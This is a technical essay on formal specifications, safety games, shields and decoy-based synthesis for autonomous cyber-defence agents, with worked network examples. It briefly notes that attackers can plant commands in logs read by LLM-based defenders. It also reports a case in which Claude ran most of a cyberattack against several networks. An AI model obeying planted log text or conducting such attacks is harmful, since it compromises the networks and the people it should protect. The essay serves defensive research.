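# Formal specifications for autonomous cyber-defence agents: goals, permitted actions, hard constraints, proof and synthesis

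## What a specification of a defensive agent contains

An autonomous defensive agent is software that observes a computer network and chooses defensive actions without a person approving each one. When it detects an intruder, it may isolate a machine by cutting its connections, restore the machine from a clean copy, monitor it more closely, set up a decoy server to distract the intruder, or patch the flaw that let the intruder in. A specification of such an agent is a mathematical statement of what the agent should achieve, what it may do and what must never happen. It must come with an environment model, which describes the network's possible states and how actions change them, and an adversary model, which describes what the attacker can see and do, and within what limits. An engineer can then try to prove that a given agent meets the specification, or have a computer work out a defence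 that does.

### From the NATO architecture to the agents of 2026

NATO's research group IST-152 began work on autonomous cyber-defence agents for military vehicles, vessels and drones in September 2016. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons for using them: a vehicle in combat may lose its radio link, it carries no cyber specialist, and the response to an attack has to start at machine speed, which people cannot match. The paper's proposed reference architecture divides the agent into functions such as sensing, planning and learning. One function, action selection, looks like a place for a specification. It takes in the proposed response plans, the agent's goals and a set of execution constraints, and removes from the plan whatever does not fit.

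The architecture left open how to write those goals down. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, revised edition, September 2019) lists a "formal language to express and compute goals and deviations from goals" among its research challenges. It also states that nobody can guarantee the agent's actions will leave friendly computers working and their data intact, and that a commander would have to weigh that risk against the damage an unanswered attack would do.

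Two kinds of defensive agent exist in 2026. The older kind uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays through simulated attacks many thousands of times and learns from a score which actions work. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called this the leading approach in an early survey written with the Alan Turing Institute. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, finds that most defensive agents still work this way. These agents are quick to pick a containment action or adjust a firewall rule. But their inputs and outputs have a fixed size, so they must be retrained for a network of a different shape or even one new defensive action, and operators cannot easily tell why an agent acted as it did. The newer kind uses a large language model,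 which reads alerts and logs as text and proposes a response. It can apply general knowledge to an unfamiliar network, but it reads commands and data in the same stream of text, so an attacker who can plant text in a log can try to give it orders. *PocketAgents* (2026) therefore treats the language model as untrusted and puts its output through a deterministic check before anything runs.

Speed pushes both kinds towards autonomy. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an attack in which its own model, Claude, ran most of the operation against several networks with little human direction. Dotterrer and colleagues write that defenders now have to react to attacks that move as fast as a language model produces text. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, from November 2026, makes the same case for automated defence, though on a page that also sells products for it. The West Point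 authors are more wary. They describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and the means of making them trustworthy, secure and governable, and they want a regulatory framework to set the "objectives, limits, and applicable law" for AI in operational use. Their research priorities for defensive agents are more realistic training environments, designs that carry over from one network to another, and better explanations of decisions, whereas formal specification starts from the objectives and limits.

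### The parts, on a network of four machines

A small network is enough to show every part of a specification. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) describes one with two target machines, t1 and t2. Machine m1 sits between the attacker and t1, and m2 sits between the attacker and t2.

| Part | What it states | In the four-machine network |
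|---|---|---|
| States | Every condition the network can be in | Four binary digits, one per machine, with a 1 where the attacker holds it: 16 states |
| Observations | What the defender sees of the state | Four sensor readings, "good" or "bad", each wrong at a known rate |
| Agent's actions | What the defender can do in one step | Reset m1, reset m2, reset everything, or wait |
| Attacker's actions | What the attacker can do in one step | Attack the next machine on a path, or lie low |
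| Transitions | How likely each next state is, given the current state and both sides' actions | An attacker on m1 may take t1 if the defender waits; a timely reset of m1 foils the attempt |
| Objective function | A formula that scores outcomes | +10 for each step with both targets safe, −30 for resetting one middle machine, −50 for resetting everything, −800 when a target falls |
| Permitted actions | What the agent may do in a given state | No reset of m2 during a backup |
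| Hard constraint | What must hold always, whatever it costs in score | m1 and m2 are never down together |

The last two entries are rules that an operator might plausibly add to Booker and Musman's model, which lets the defender take any of the four actions at any time. A specification can only constrain what its state records, and the model's sixteen states record only who holds each machine. The first rule, about backups, therefore has no meaning until someone adds a fifth digit to the state for whether a backup is running.

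Permitted actions and hard constraints overlap, but the set of permitted actions applies to a single moment, while a hard constraint covers the whole course of events. For example, the agent that Kott, Théron and colleagues describe may delete or quarantine software only on the computer where the agent resides, and only under rules of engagement. Such a list can be too weak by itself, because an action that looks harmless now may lead to a state from which no later action can prevent a violation of the constraint. One solution is a shield, a table or program that removes such actions in advance.

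Objective functions vary a good deal in form. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, report on a NATO workshop in Prague whose participants sketched a toy agent, AGENTX, that manages decoy servers in a cloud. Its score is

R = a · (attacks on decoys ÷ attacks on real servers) + b · (resources freed ÷ total resources) + c · (justified calls for help ÷ false alarms),

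with the resources term turning negative when an action uses resources up. The weights a, b and c say how much each matters, and the workshop left them for later tuning. Booker and Musman admit that they chose their own prices "somewhat arbitrarily". Nothing in either formula forbids anything, which will matter shortly.

Put together, the parts allow a claim of the form

D ∥ N ∥ A ⊨ φ.

The formula means that when the defender D runs in the network N against the attacker A, every possible course of events satisfies the condition φ. This claim depends on N and A, so a proof of it guarantees nothing on a real network that can do things N leaves out, or against an attacker who has a move that A lacks.

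### Three models of the contest

The simplest mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward and a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state so as to collect the most reward on average. Unlike a bare list of states, the process includes chance and time, so the agent can accept a small loss now to avoid a large one later.

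It also assumes that the agent knows the state, which no network defender does. The partially observed form, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and a function giving the probability of each observation in each state. The agent then acts on a belief, meaning a probability for every state, and revises it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the attacker holds m1 at 5 per cent, and the sensor on m1 catches 80 per cent of real compromises but raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when m1 is clean. After one alarm the belief rises to 0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 30 per cent. The machine is still more likely clean than not, and whether to reset it depends on the penalties assigned to resets and compromises. Even on simplified problems of this sort, Booker and Musman found optimal policies whose decision graphs had over 100,000 nodes.

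In both of these frames the attacker is part of the weather: the attacker's habits sit inside the transition probabilities. A two-player game gives the attacker moves of their own, and the defender looks for the policy with the best result against the worst reply:

max over defender policies, min over attacker policies, of the expected score.

This changes the question from how the defender fares against a particular attacker to what it can guarantee against every attacker within the limits. Booker and Musman considered the game model but decided against it, because solvers for games with hidden information handled only small cases and a policy built for the worst opponent does not exploit the mistakes of a weaker one. Any assurance therefore covers only the attacker whose habits went into their model, although they point out that a worst-case attacker can be written in. The modeller also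 decides what the attacker knows. The original version of the Cyber Security Game, their simulator for attacks on larger systems, made the cautious assumption that the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

### Always and eventually

A score adds up what happened. Many requirements on a defender are about order instead, such as that a machine comes back after it goes down. Temporal logic is a notation for statements of that sort about a run, the sequence of states that the network passes through. Its two basic operators are G, read "always", and F, read "eventually". The hard constraint from the table becomes

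G ¬(m1 down ∧ m2 down),

which reads: at every point in the run, it is not the case that both are down. Nesting the operators gives

G (attacker holds m1 → F m1 clean),

so that whenever the attacker takes m1, the defender at some later point gets it back.

The first formula is a safety property, which requires that a bad event never happens. The second is a liveness property, which requires that a good event eventually happens. When a run violates a safety property, a finite initial part of the run is enough to prove it, whatever happens afterwards. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) includes a proof that its rules for security-testing agents have this feature, so a finite log can prove that an agent broke them. No finite log can prove that an agent violated the second formula, because the repair might still come later. Engineers often avoid this problem by adding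 a deadline. "Clean again within ten steps" is a safety property, because an eleventh step without a repair proves a violation.

A specification normally needs both safety and liveness properties. An agent that permanently switches off every machine satisfies many safety properties, such as never letting an intruder read a file, but it also stops the work of the organisation that relies on the network. Liveness properties, or deadlines in their place, rule out such an agent.

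Ordinary temporal logic describes runs of a system but not who caused them. Extensions for games add an operator that expresses what a group of players can enforce. *ATL\*AS* (2025), named after a tool for checking such statements, gives an example with five critical servers, two defenders who share a budget, and one attacker who wants to steal data, corrupt files or disable a machine. The logic can express whether the defenders have a joint strategy that, whatever the attacker does, prevents a breach before the budget runs out. Each attack in the example has a fixed duration, so "eventually" means "before the attack ends".

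### Why a hard constraint is not a large penalty

Replacing hard constraints with heavy penalties in the objective function can go wrong, as the four-machine network shows. Resetting everything takes m1 and m2 down together, which breaks the operator's rule. Suppose the operator relies on the 50-point penalty to discourage this action instead of writing the rule as a constraint.

Now the agent comes to believe, with probability 10 per cent, that the attacker holds one of the middle machines, as likely m1 as m2, and will take the target behind it on the next move unless a reset intervenes. Looking one step ahead, with the 10 points due only if both targets survive, it works out its options:

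- Waiting scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 800 = −71.
- Resetting m1 alone removes half the risk and scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 800 − 30 = −60.5. Resetting m2 alone scores the same.
- Resetting everything scores 10 − 50 = −40.

The agent resets everything. It is working as specified, because the operator set a finite penalty for the violation and resetting everything still scores highest after the penalty is subtracted. A hard constraint removes this third option, so the agent resets one machine and scores 20.5 points less than it would have by resetting everything.

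A larger penalty would help up to a point. In this one-step case, the agent gains most from breaking the rule when it is certain that the attacker holds one of the two machines, and a penalty above 435 points stops it even then. So a penalty can work like a constraint on the agent's own actions, provided that the designer knows the largest loss the agent could ever avoid by breaking the rule. If someone later revalues the targets at 8,000 points, the penalty has to rise above 4,035, and a penalty of 500 that used to be safe stops working without warning.

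No finite penalty can enforce a rule about outcomes that depend on chance, because the agent will still accept a small enough risk of breaking it. Suppose the rule is that no target may ever fall, and the agent sees a 3 per cent risk on the path through m1 and none on the other path. Waiting scores 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 800 = −14.3 and resetting m1 scores 10 − 30 = −20, so the agent waits. It would reset m1 only if the risk exceeded about 3.7 per cent. Raising the penalty to 8,000 points lowers that threshold to about 0.37 per cent, but the agent would still accept any risk below it.

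A hard constraint does not allow that risk, but keeping it can greatly lower the defender's score. Suppose that the attacker can take one machine per step, that a reset in the same step defeats the attack, and that the network starts clean. Then the defender can protect both targets forever by resetting m1 and m2 in turn, without looking at the sensors. This policy also keeps the operator's other rule, because the two machines are never down together. But it scores −20 at every step, even when nobody is attacking. And if the attacker holds both middle machines at the start, no permitted action saves both targets. Solving a safety game, which the defender wins if play never reaches an unsafe state, identifies the starting states from which the defender cannot guarantee a win.

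### Proving, computing and checking

The policy of resetting in turn also helps distinguish three uses of a specification. One is verification, which proves that an existing agent satisfies the specification. For this policy the argument is short: an attacker can take a target only by holding its middle machine through a full step without a reset, and no machine goes two steps without one. For larger systems, people use software such as an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. They use it to search for a run that breaks the rule, and if none exists, the rule holds in the model. When more assurance is worth the labour, they write a machine-checked proof, in which a small trusted program verifies every step.

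In synthesis, the engineer supplies the models and constraints but no agent, and an algorithm either computes an agent that satisfies the constraints by construction or reports that none exists. Given the rules above and a clean start, it could return the alternating policy. If the attacker controlled both middle machines at the start, it would report that no such agent exists, which is useful to know before an attack.

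Runtime enforcement has the weakest requirements. It leaves the agent unchanged and checks each action just before execution, blocking or changing any that breaks a rule. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) does this with permissions written as decidable constraints, meaning that a program can always determine in finite time whether an action complies. The check does not depend on how the agent reached its decision, so it suits neural networks that nobody can interpret. But because such a checker evaluates only the past and the proposed action, it can block a reset of the whole network but cannot make an idle agent restore a machine.

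Researchers disagree about which of these uses a defensive agent needs, and they hold four main views. Some would write the specification first and have an algorithm derive the defender from it, so that the guarantee is there from the start. Others would train the defender by whatever method works best and then hold it to a short list of hard constraints, by proof or by checking each action. A third group would state the goal as a reward, let the agent find its own way of earning it, and judge the result by trials against realistic attacks. A fourth group would require a proof of each defence the agent produces, such as a patch or a firewall configuration, before it is used, without trying to prove anything about the agent itself.

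## The case for deriving the defender from its specification

Trials can show that a defensive agent lost to one attacker and held out against others, but not that a network is impossible to defend, because a better agent might always turn up. This limitation motivates the case for deriving the defender from its specification. Advocates argue that once the network, the attacker and the hard constraints are written down, a computation will either find a defence that cannot fail within the model or prove that no defence exists. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) applies this approach to a network of five machines.

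### From circuits to intruders

The idea comes from circuit design. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a procedure that takes a description of how a circuit's outputs should respond to its inputs, decides whether any circuit could behave that way, and builds one if so. Amir Pnueli recalls in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (2006) that early attempts to do the same for programs worked only if the program's environment cooperated fully. In *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989), Pnueli and Roni Rosner wanted the program to meet its specification in every possible environment, including a hostile one. Their approach, known as reactive synthesis, suits security because the environment there is hostile.

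A specification can be free of contradictions and still be impossible to meet. Pnueli's example requires an output to match an input that arrives later, which would take clairvoyance. So would a requirement that a defender isolate a machine just before each surprise attack on it. The general method's worst-case running time also grows doubly exponentially, which Pnueli writes discouraged research for a long time. But in the same year, 1989, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham showed that synthesis from a specification of the form "always p" takes only linear time. Hard constraints have this form, so the case for deriving a defender rests mostly on them.

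The other half came from network security. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), Jha, Sheyner and Wing treated a break-in as the violation of a safety property, such as "the intruder never has administrator rights on the database host". They modified a model checker, a program that searches a model for violations, to return every successful attack instead of a single example. They could then search the resulting attack graph for the smallest set of security measures that blocks all the attacks. The administrator puts those measures in place before an attack and does nothing during it. In *Secure-by-synthesis network with active deception and temporal logic specifications* (2020), Fu, Kulkarni and colleagues object that a modern defender also acts during the attack, for example by stopping a service or changing which machines can reach each other. Adding those moves to the graph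 (and, in their paper, decoys) turns it into a two-player game between attacker and defender.

### Solving a safety game

A position in a safety game records the state of the network and whose turn it is. The unsafe positions are those that break a hard constraint, and the defender wins if play never reaches one. To solve the game, an algorithm works backwards. It marks the unsafe positions as lost and then goes through the others repeatedly, with a different rule for each side:

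- A position where the attacker moves is lost if at least one move leads to a lost position.
- A position where the defender moves is lost only if every move leads to a lost position.

With U for the unsafe positions and L for the lost ones, this reads

L₀ = U,

Lₖ₊₁ = Lₖ ∪ {attacker positions with some move into Lₖ} ∪ {defender positions with every move into Lₖ}.

The algorithm stops at a fixed point, when a pass adds no new lost positions. The lost positions then form the attractor, and all the others form the winning region.

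The four-machine network from the previous section is small enough to solve by hand. We assume that the two sides take turns and that both can see who holds each machine. The attacker can take one machine per turn, and must hold m1 to reach t1 and m2 to reach t2. The defender can reset m1, reset m2 or wait, but may not reset both at once. A position is unsafe if the attacker holds a target.

| Attacker holds | Attacker to move | Defender to move |
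|---|---|---|
| Neither middle machine | Winning | Winning: any action |
| m1 only | Lost on pass 1 | Winning: must reset m1 |
| m2 only | Lost on pass 1 | Winning: must reset m2 |
| Both | Lost on pass 1 | Lost on pass 2 |

On the first pass, the algorithm marks every position in which it is the attacker's turn and the attacker holds a middle machine, because the attacker can then take the target behind it. On the second pass, it marks the position in which it is the defender's turn and both middle machines, m1 and m2, are compromised, because resetting either one leaves the attacker on the other, and waiting is no better. The third pass marks no new positions, because an attacker who holds neither middle machine can take only one before the defender resets it.

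The algorithm proves which positions the defender can win from and which it cannot. Within the winning region, every defender position has at least one move that stays inside, and no attacker move leads out, since otherwise the algorithm would have marked the position as lost. A defender who always picks a move that stays inside therefore never reaches an unsafe position. Outside the region, the attacker can force a violation within k moves from any position marked on pass k, by always moving to a position marked earlier. Every position is therefore winning for either the defender or the attacker. *Games on Graphs* (2024) sets out this theorem, called determinacy, for finite games. It means that if the algorithm finds no defence from a position, none exists.

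The engineer builds the shield by listing the actions that lead to another winning position, for each winning position where the defender moves. The right-hand column of the table shows these actions. When the attacker holds only m1, the shield rules out both waiting and resetting m2, although neither would break a rule immediately.

A shield usually permits more than one action, and any rule for choosing among the permitted actions gives a safe defender. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, value this because it separates safety from performance, so the shield can enforce the constraints while another component picks the most useful of the permitted actions. They also warn that if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

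### Five hosts and 150,000 positions

The network in Hsain and Almuhammadi has five hosts: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker starts at the gateway and can spread along six one-way links. One of these links, created by a forgotten VPN setting, runs from the gateway straight to the workstation, bypassing the web server.

Each host is clean, compromised, detected (the attacker is in, and the defender knows), isolated or destroyed. The defender can monitor a host, which turns "compromised" into "detected", isolate it, restore an isolated host to clean, or fix a destroyed one, which also makes it clean. The attacker can spread to a clean host that has a link from a compromised or detected one, and can destroy a host it has broken into. Either side may also pass. The defender has to keep two rules:

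G ¬(database bad ∧ backup bad) and G (active hosts ≥ 3).

"Bad" means compromised, detected or destroyed, and "active" means neither isolated nor destroyed. The attacker is also limited to two destroy actions in the whole game.

Here are the first five moves of one possible game:

| Move | Gateway | Web server | Workstation | Database | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | compromised | clean | clean | clean | clean |
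| 1. Attacker spreads to workstation | compromised | clean | compromised | clean | clean |
| 2. Defender monitors workstation | compromised | clean | detected | clean | clean |
| 3. Attacker spreads to database | compromised | clean | detected | compromised | clean |
| 4. Defender isolates database | compromised | clean | detected | isolated | clean |
| 5. Attacker destroys workstation | compromised | clean | destroyed | isolated | clean |

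The attacker uses the VPN link on the first move. The defender's reply wastes a turn in this model, because isolation works as well on a compromised host as on a detected one, and both sides already see every status. After the third move, one of the two critical hosts is bad, which the rules allow, and the fourth move repairs it.

The position after the fifth move shows why a shield is useful. Three hosts are active, exactly the minimum, and the attacker still has the gateway and one destroy action. Isolating the gateway, which might be an operator's instinct, would leave only two active hosts and break the rule immediately. Waiting would also lead to a violation, because the attacker would destroy the gateway next. Fixing the workstation brings the number of active hosts back to four, and from there the defender can stay safe.

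Each position in the game that the algorithm solves combines the statuses of the five hosts, whose turn it is, a six-valued record of whether the defender's rules have held so far, and a four-valued count of destroy actions. That makes 5⁵ × 2 × 6 × 4 = 150,000 positions, and each further host would multiply the number by at least five. Exactly 100,000 positions are unsafe from the start, because four of the six values in the record mean a broken rule. This proportion would be the same for any network. The next passes mark 19,238, 6,392, 256 and 384 more positions as unsafe. That leaves 23,730 winning positions, including the starting position, so Hsain and Almuhammadi certify the network as defensible.

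A person can check this certificate without a computer. On the first turn the defender isolates the database and never reconnects it. On every later turn it fixes any host that the attacker has just destroyed. An isolated host does not count as bad, and the attacker can neither spread to it nor destroy it, so the first rule holds for good. With one host isolated and at most one destroyed, three are always active, so the second rule also holds. If the attacker destroys the gateway first, it loses its only foothold and can do nothing more. The strategy does not depend on the links between the hosts or on the attacker's limit.

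If the minimum is raised from three active hosts to four, the defender can no longer win, however much it is trained. The attacker first spreads to a second host. If the defender then isolates any host, four are left, and the attacker destroys one that it still holds, which leaves three. If the defender never isolates a host, the attacker spreads until it has both the database and the backup, because the defender has no other way to remove an intruder.

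A designer can also learn from such a negative answer what to change. Pnueli describes an arbiter that shares one resource between two clients. The algorithm finds the specification unrealizable because it lacks the assumption that a client will release the resource, and without that assumption the arbiter may never be able to serve the other client.

### Limits on the attacker and on the defender

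The attacker's limit on destroy actions needs different treatment from the defender's rules. Hsain and Almuhammadi exclude attacker moves that exceed the limit from the computation. If a third destroy action were instead classed as unsafe, like any other forbidden event, the algorithm would mark every position as lost, because the attacker could exceed its limit from any of them. The attacker can select a destroy action on any turn, even against a clean host, where the action has no effect but still counts towards the limit.

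Much of the work on reactive synthesis handles such limits with an implication that if the environment satisfies the assumptions, the system satisfies its guarantees. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning the match or by injuring a player. Similarly, if a synthesised defender's guarantees assume that the monitoring server always answers, the defender could meet its specification by isolating that server. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) therefore requires assumptions that the system cannot trivially falsify.

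Hsain and Almuhammadi close the loophole by accepting only limits that the attacker's own moves can break. For a simple limit on the number of destroy actions, the implication would give the same result, since the defender cannot force the attacker to take one. The practical advantage of their version is that an analyst can change the attacker's limit or the defender's rules separately and see what each change does.

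Neither treatment covers an attacker who actually exceeds the limit. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes at a time, which might stop serving every plane when the 100th arrives. In the five-host game, the attacker has no legal move after a third destroy action, so the algorithm counts those attacker positions as winning for the defender unless they are already unsafe. These 6,250 positions make up over a quarter of the winning region, though no legal play reaches them. If an operator consulted a shield in one of them, it would permit any action that does not immediately break a rule, regardless of what could follow.

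Within the model, restricting the attacker can never shrink the winning region. The proof is by induction on the passes of the algorithm, comparing the game with the restriction to the game without it. Both games begin with the same unsafe positions. Suppose that, after some number of passes, every position lost in the restricted game is also lost in the unrestricted one. If the next pass marks an attacker position in the restricted game, the attacker has a permitted move from it to a lost position. The same move exists in the unrestricted game and leads to a lost position there too. If the pass marks a defender position, all the defender's moves from it lead to lost positions, and the defender has the same moves in both games. In either case the position is also lost in the unrestricted game, so the relation holds after every pass. Every position that is winning without the restriction is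 therefore still winning with it.

A certificate against a strong attacker therefore covers every weaker one, so a designer who is unsure what the attacker can do should assume it can do more rather than less. Assuming a stronger attacker shrinks the winning region, which falls from 23,730 positions to 20,526 when destroy actions are unlimited.

Taking moves away from the defender can only weaken it. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (Cortes, Leneutre and colleagues, 2025) shows how a limit on the defender can determine whether a defence exists. The defender sees where the attacker is in an attack graph and can temporarily block some of the attacker's next steps by reconfiguring part of the system. Each block has a cost, because reconfiguring disrupts services, and the total cost at any moment must stay within a budget. In three of the example's six states, the attacker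 has administrator rights on a critical server, and in the last of those three the defender also learns who the attacker is.

Whenever the attacker gains those rights, the defender must identify it within three time units. With a budget of 3, the defender can do this by blocking the side exits, which leaves the attacker only a path to the state that reveals it. With a budget below 3, no strategy works. A stricter goal, that the attacker has no such rights before the defender identifies it, can be met with a budget of 4. These results assume that the attacker keeps moving, but they give the exact budget needed for a guarantee, which a designer would struggle to obtain from trials.

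### Equal certificates, unequal defences

One objection is that a certificate shows only whether a defender meets its specification, and a defender that meets it may still protect the network badly. Bloem and colleagues note that some systems that satisfy a specification are more desirable than others. In the five-host network, compromised hosts count as active, so the defender keeps both rules even when the attacker holds the gateway, the web server, the workstation and the backup, as long as the database stays isolated. The certificate remains valid in that state, although no host is clean.

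Hsain and Almuhammadi accept that the certificate does not measure degree, and they add a second, adaptive layer of measurement. They use two reinforcement learners, one for each side, and confine both to the winning region and to permitted moves. The defender's reward on each step is twice the share of clean hosts, minus one, and the attacker's reward is the negative of that. When all the hosts are clean, there is a one-in-ten chance that a new attack begins from the gateway. Hsain and Almuhammadi run the learners for 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each and report the average share of clean hosts over the last 200 episodes, across ten separate runs.

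They did this for the original network and for four variants, each with a single change. All five are certified as defensible.

| Configuration | Winning positions | Share of positions not unsafe at the start | Defender's actions permitted, on average | Hosts clean after both sides learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23,730 | 47.5% | 72% | 53.9% |
| Fully connected, 13 links instead of 6 | 23,310 | 46.6% | 71% | 22.7% |
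| Unlimited destroy actions | 20,526 | 41.1% | 46% | 47.5% |
| Only two hosts need to be active | 33,966 | 67.9% | 82% | 77.9% |
| VPN bypass removed | 23,858 | 47.7% | 73% | 80.7% |

In the fully connected network, all hosts except the backup are linked to each other in both directions, and the backup can be reached only from the database. The column of permitted actions slightly overstates the defender's options because it includes actions with no effect, such as fixing a host that is already clean. The paper also reports a score for how strongly the lost positions cluster at particular distances from a violation, which ranks the five configurations in almost the same order as the winning share does.

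The fully connected network and the one without the bypass differ by only 548 winning positions out of 150,000. Yet after both sides have learned, the fully connected network keeps 22.7 per cent of its hosts clean and the one without the bypass keeps 80.7 per cent. Hsain and Almuhammadi's explanation is that links govern how fast a compromise spreads, but none of the defender's actions depends on them, so extra links rarely take away its last safe response. Deleting the bypass raised the share of clean hosts from 53.9 to 80.7 per cent. The attacker could no longer force a violation from 128 positions where it had previously needed three or four moves, but the number of positions from which it can force one in exactly one or exactly two moves did not change.

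Isolating the database works whatever the links are, so under these rules the certificate could not have distinguished between the designs. Hsain and Almuhammadi also tried 90 randomly generated networks with the same rules, and every one was defensible. Half of the method's appeal is that it can also show when a network cannot be defended, but their experiments never produced that result. The version with four active hosts shows that a slightly stricter rule is enough to produce it.

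Allowing the attacker unlimited destruction cuts the defender's permitted actions by more than a third, but it lowers the share of clean hosts only from 53.9 to 47.5 per cent, because a destroy action has no effect on a clean host. Early in training, the defender did better against this attacker than against the limited one. The unlimited attacker was still choosing many of its moves at random and wasted more of them on destroy actions instead of spreading, which is the only way to reduce the number of clean hosts. It overtook the limited attacker only after well over half of the training. The theorem about restricting the attacker applies to the winning region and does not guarantee what learners will do.

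The adaptive layer answers the objection, but with a weaker kind of evidence. A theorem about the model establishes that the defender never breaks a rule in these runs. The share of hosts it keeps clean, 80.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 79.4 to 82.1 per cent), is only a measurement of how two particular learners played. Both were still making a tenth of their moves at random during the measurement, and a cleverer attacker might lower the figure. However few hosts the defender keeps clean, the certificate still guarantees that the database and the backup are never both bad and that three hosts stay active.

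The scores can mislead when the rules change. Requiring two active hosts instead of three enlarges the winning region by 43 per cent and raises the share of clean hosts to 77.9 per cent. On paper this is the most defensible of the five configurations, but that is because it certifies a weaker property, under which the organisation may have to run on two machines. Removing the bypass keeps slightly more hosts clean and retains the requirement for three active hosts.

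## Deriving defences that use decoys and false information

When the defender is in a losing position in a safety game, the attacker can force a violation, but only by playing the right moves. An attacker who mistakes a decoy server for the real database may attack the decoy instead of making the winning move. The ordinary game cannot represent this mistake, because both players see the same network and agree on which machines matter. A designer could delete from the game the moves that only a fully informed attacker would prefer, but would need a reason to think a real attacker will not make them.

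### Two versions of the same network

Hypergames supply such a reason. In a hypergame, each player plays the game it believes it is in. Peter Bennett introduced the idea in 1977, and Kulkarni and Fu (2020), in *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense*, apply it to networks. Let G₁ be the true game and G₂ the attacker's version of it. If neither side knows that the versions differ, the two play a level-1 hypergame, H¹ = ⟨G₁, G₂⟩. If the defender knows, they play a level-2 hypergame:

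H² = ⟨H¹, G₂⟩.

The defender reasons about both games, while the attacker reasons only about G₂. In the simplest case, the two games have the same positions and moves and differ only in their labels, so a server labelled "decoy" in one is labelled "target" in the other.

Game theorists more often model missing information with Bayesian games, in which each player assigns probabilities to what it does not know. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses hypergames instead, because Bayesian games fit badly when a player is unaware of its own mistake. For example, an attacker who has never considered that a server might be fake cannot assign a probability to that possibility.

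In the game that Fu and colleagues build from an attack graph, a position records which machine the attacker is on, its privileges there, whose turn it is and which services are running on each machine. The attacker's goal is a formula in temporal logic, often just F target. Kulkarni and Fu also use

F (node 2 ∧ F node 3),

which requires the attacker to visit node 2 and then node 3. A network position does not show whether the attacker has already been to node 2, so a small automaton keeps track of how much of the formula has come true. Pairing every network position with every state of the automaton turns the formula into a set of positions to reach, and the backward algorithm applies again.

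Decoys require two such records, one of what the attack has achieved and one of what the attacker thinks it has achieved. The two records differ, for instance, when the attacker has broken into a decoy without knowing that it is a decoy.

### One decoy and five positions

Fu and colleagues illustrate their method on a game with five positions. The game could represent a defender who can route an intruder to either of two machines, A or B.

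| Position | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Defender | Route the attacker to A or to B |
| Machine A | Attacker | Take the database, take the decoy, or go back to the start |
| Machine B | Attacker | Take the decoy, or move to A |
| Database | Nobody | The attack has succeeded |
| Decoy | Nobody | The attack is over, and the attacker thinks it has succeeded |

The defence comes out of four steps:

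1. Solve the true game. An attacker who knows about the decoy ignores it. A is lost because it leads to the database, B is lost because it leads to A, and the start is lost because both routes are.
2. Solve the attacker's version, in which the database and the decoy are both targets. The attacker believes that it can reach a target in one move from A or B, and in two from the start.
3. Remove the moves that the attacker would think pointless. Suppose it is greedy, meaning that every move must bring it closer to a supposed target. At B it takes the decoy, since going to A would still leave it one move away. The move from B to A therefore disappears.
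4. Solve the safety game on what remains. B now leads only to the decoy, so it is safe, and so is the start.

With one decoy, the defender can win from a starting position that was previously lost, by routing the attacker to B. Fu and colleagues then compute where in the safe region the defender can also force the attacker into the decoy and study its methods. In this example, the same strategy keeps the system safe and forces the attacker into the decoy.

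The defender must also avoid revealing the deception, so Kulkarni and Fu restrict it to moves that make sense in the attacker's version of the game. Where the attacker thinks it is winning, any move is allowed, because all the defender's moves look equally hopeless. Where the attacker thinks it is losing, the defender may use only moves that would preserve the advantage the attacker believes the defender has.

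A more patient attacker defeats this defence. It will make any move after which it still expects to win eventually, and it chooses among such moves at random. It is therefore willing to go from B to A, so step 3 removes nothing and the defender again loses from the start.

### Results on small networks

Fu and colleagues tested the method on two invented networks. The first has four hosts. The attacker wants to reach host 3, and host 2 is a decoy that looks just as valuable. The second has seven hosts. The attacker must visit two critical hosts, and the decoy resembles one of them. The defender can suspend non-critical services. The table shows how many positions the defender wins from and whether the starting position is one of them.

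| Network and defender's goal | Informed attacker | Deceived, greedy | Deceived, patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hosts, 259 positions: stop the attack | 187, start lost | 191, start won | 187, start lost |
| 4 hosts: stop it and lure the attacker into the decoy | 116, start lost | 134, start won | 130, start lost |
| 7 hosts, 28,519 positions: stop the attack | 17,013, start won | 17,170, start won | 17,013, start won |
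| 7 hosts: stop it and lure the attacker into the decoy | 10,782, start lost | 10,964, start won | 10,802, start won |

Against the greedy attacker, the decoy rescues only four positions in the small network, but one of them is the start. Against the patient attacker, it does not help stop the attack in either network. The same would be true in any network, because a fake target can only make positions look better to the attacker. Any move that wins for the attacker therefore also leads to a position where the attacker expects to win, so a patient attacker may make it. The decoy can guarantee a defence only if the false belief makes the winning move look bad. In the five-position game, it does so only because the attacker is in a hurry.

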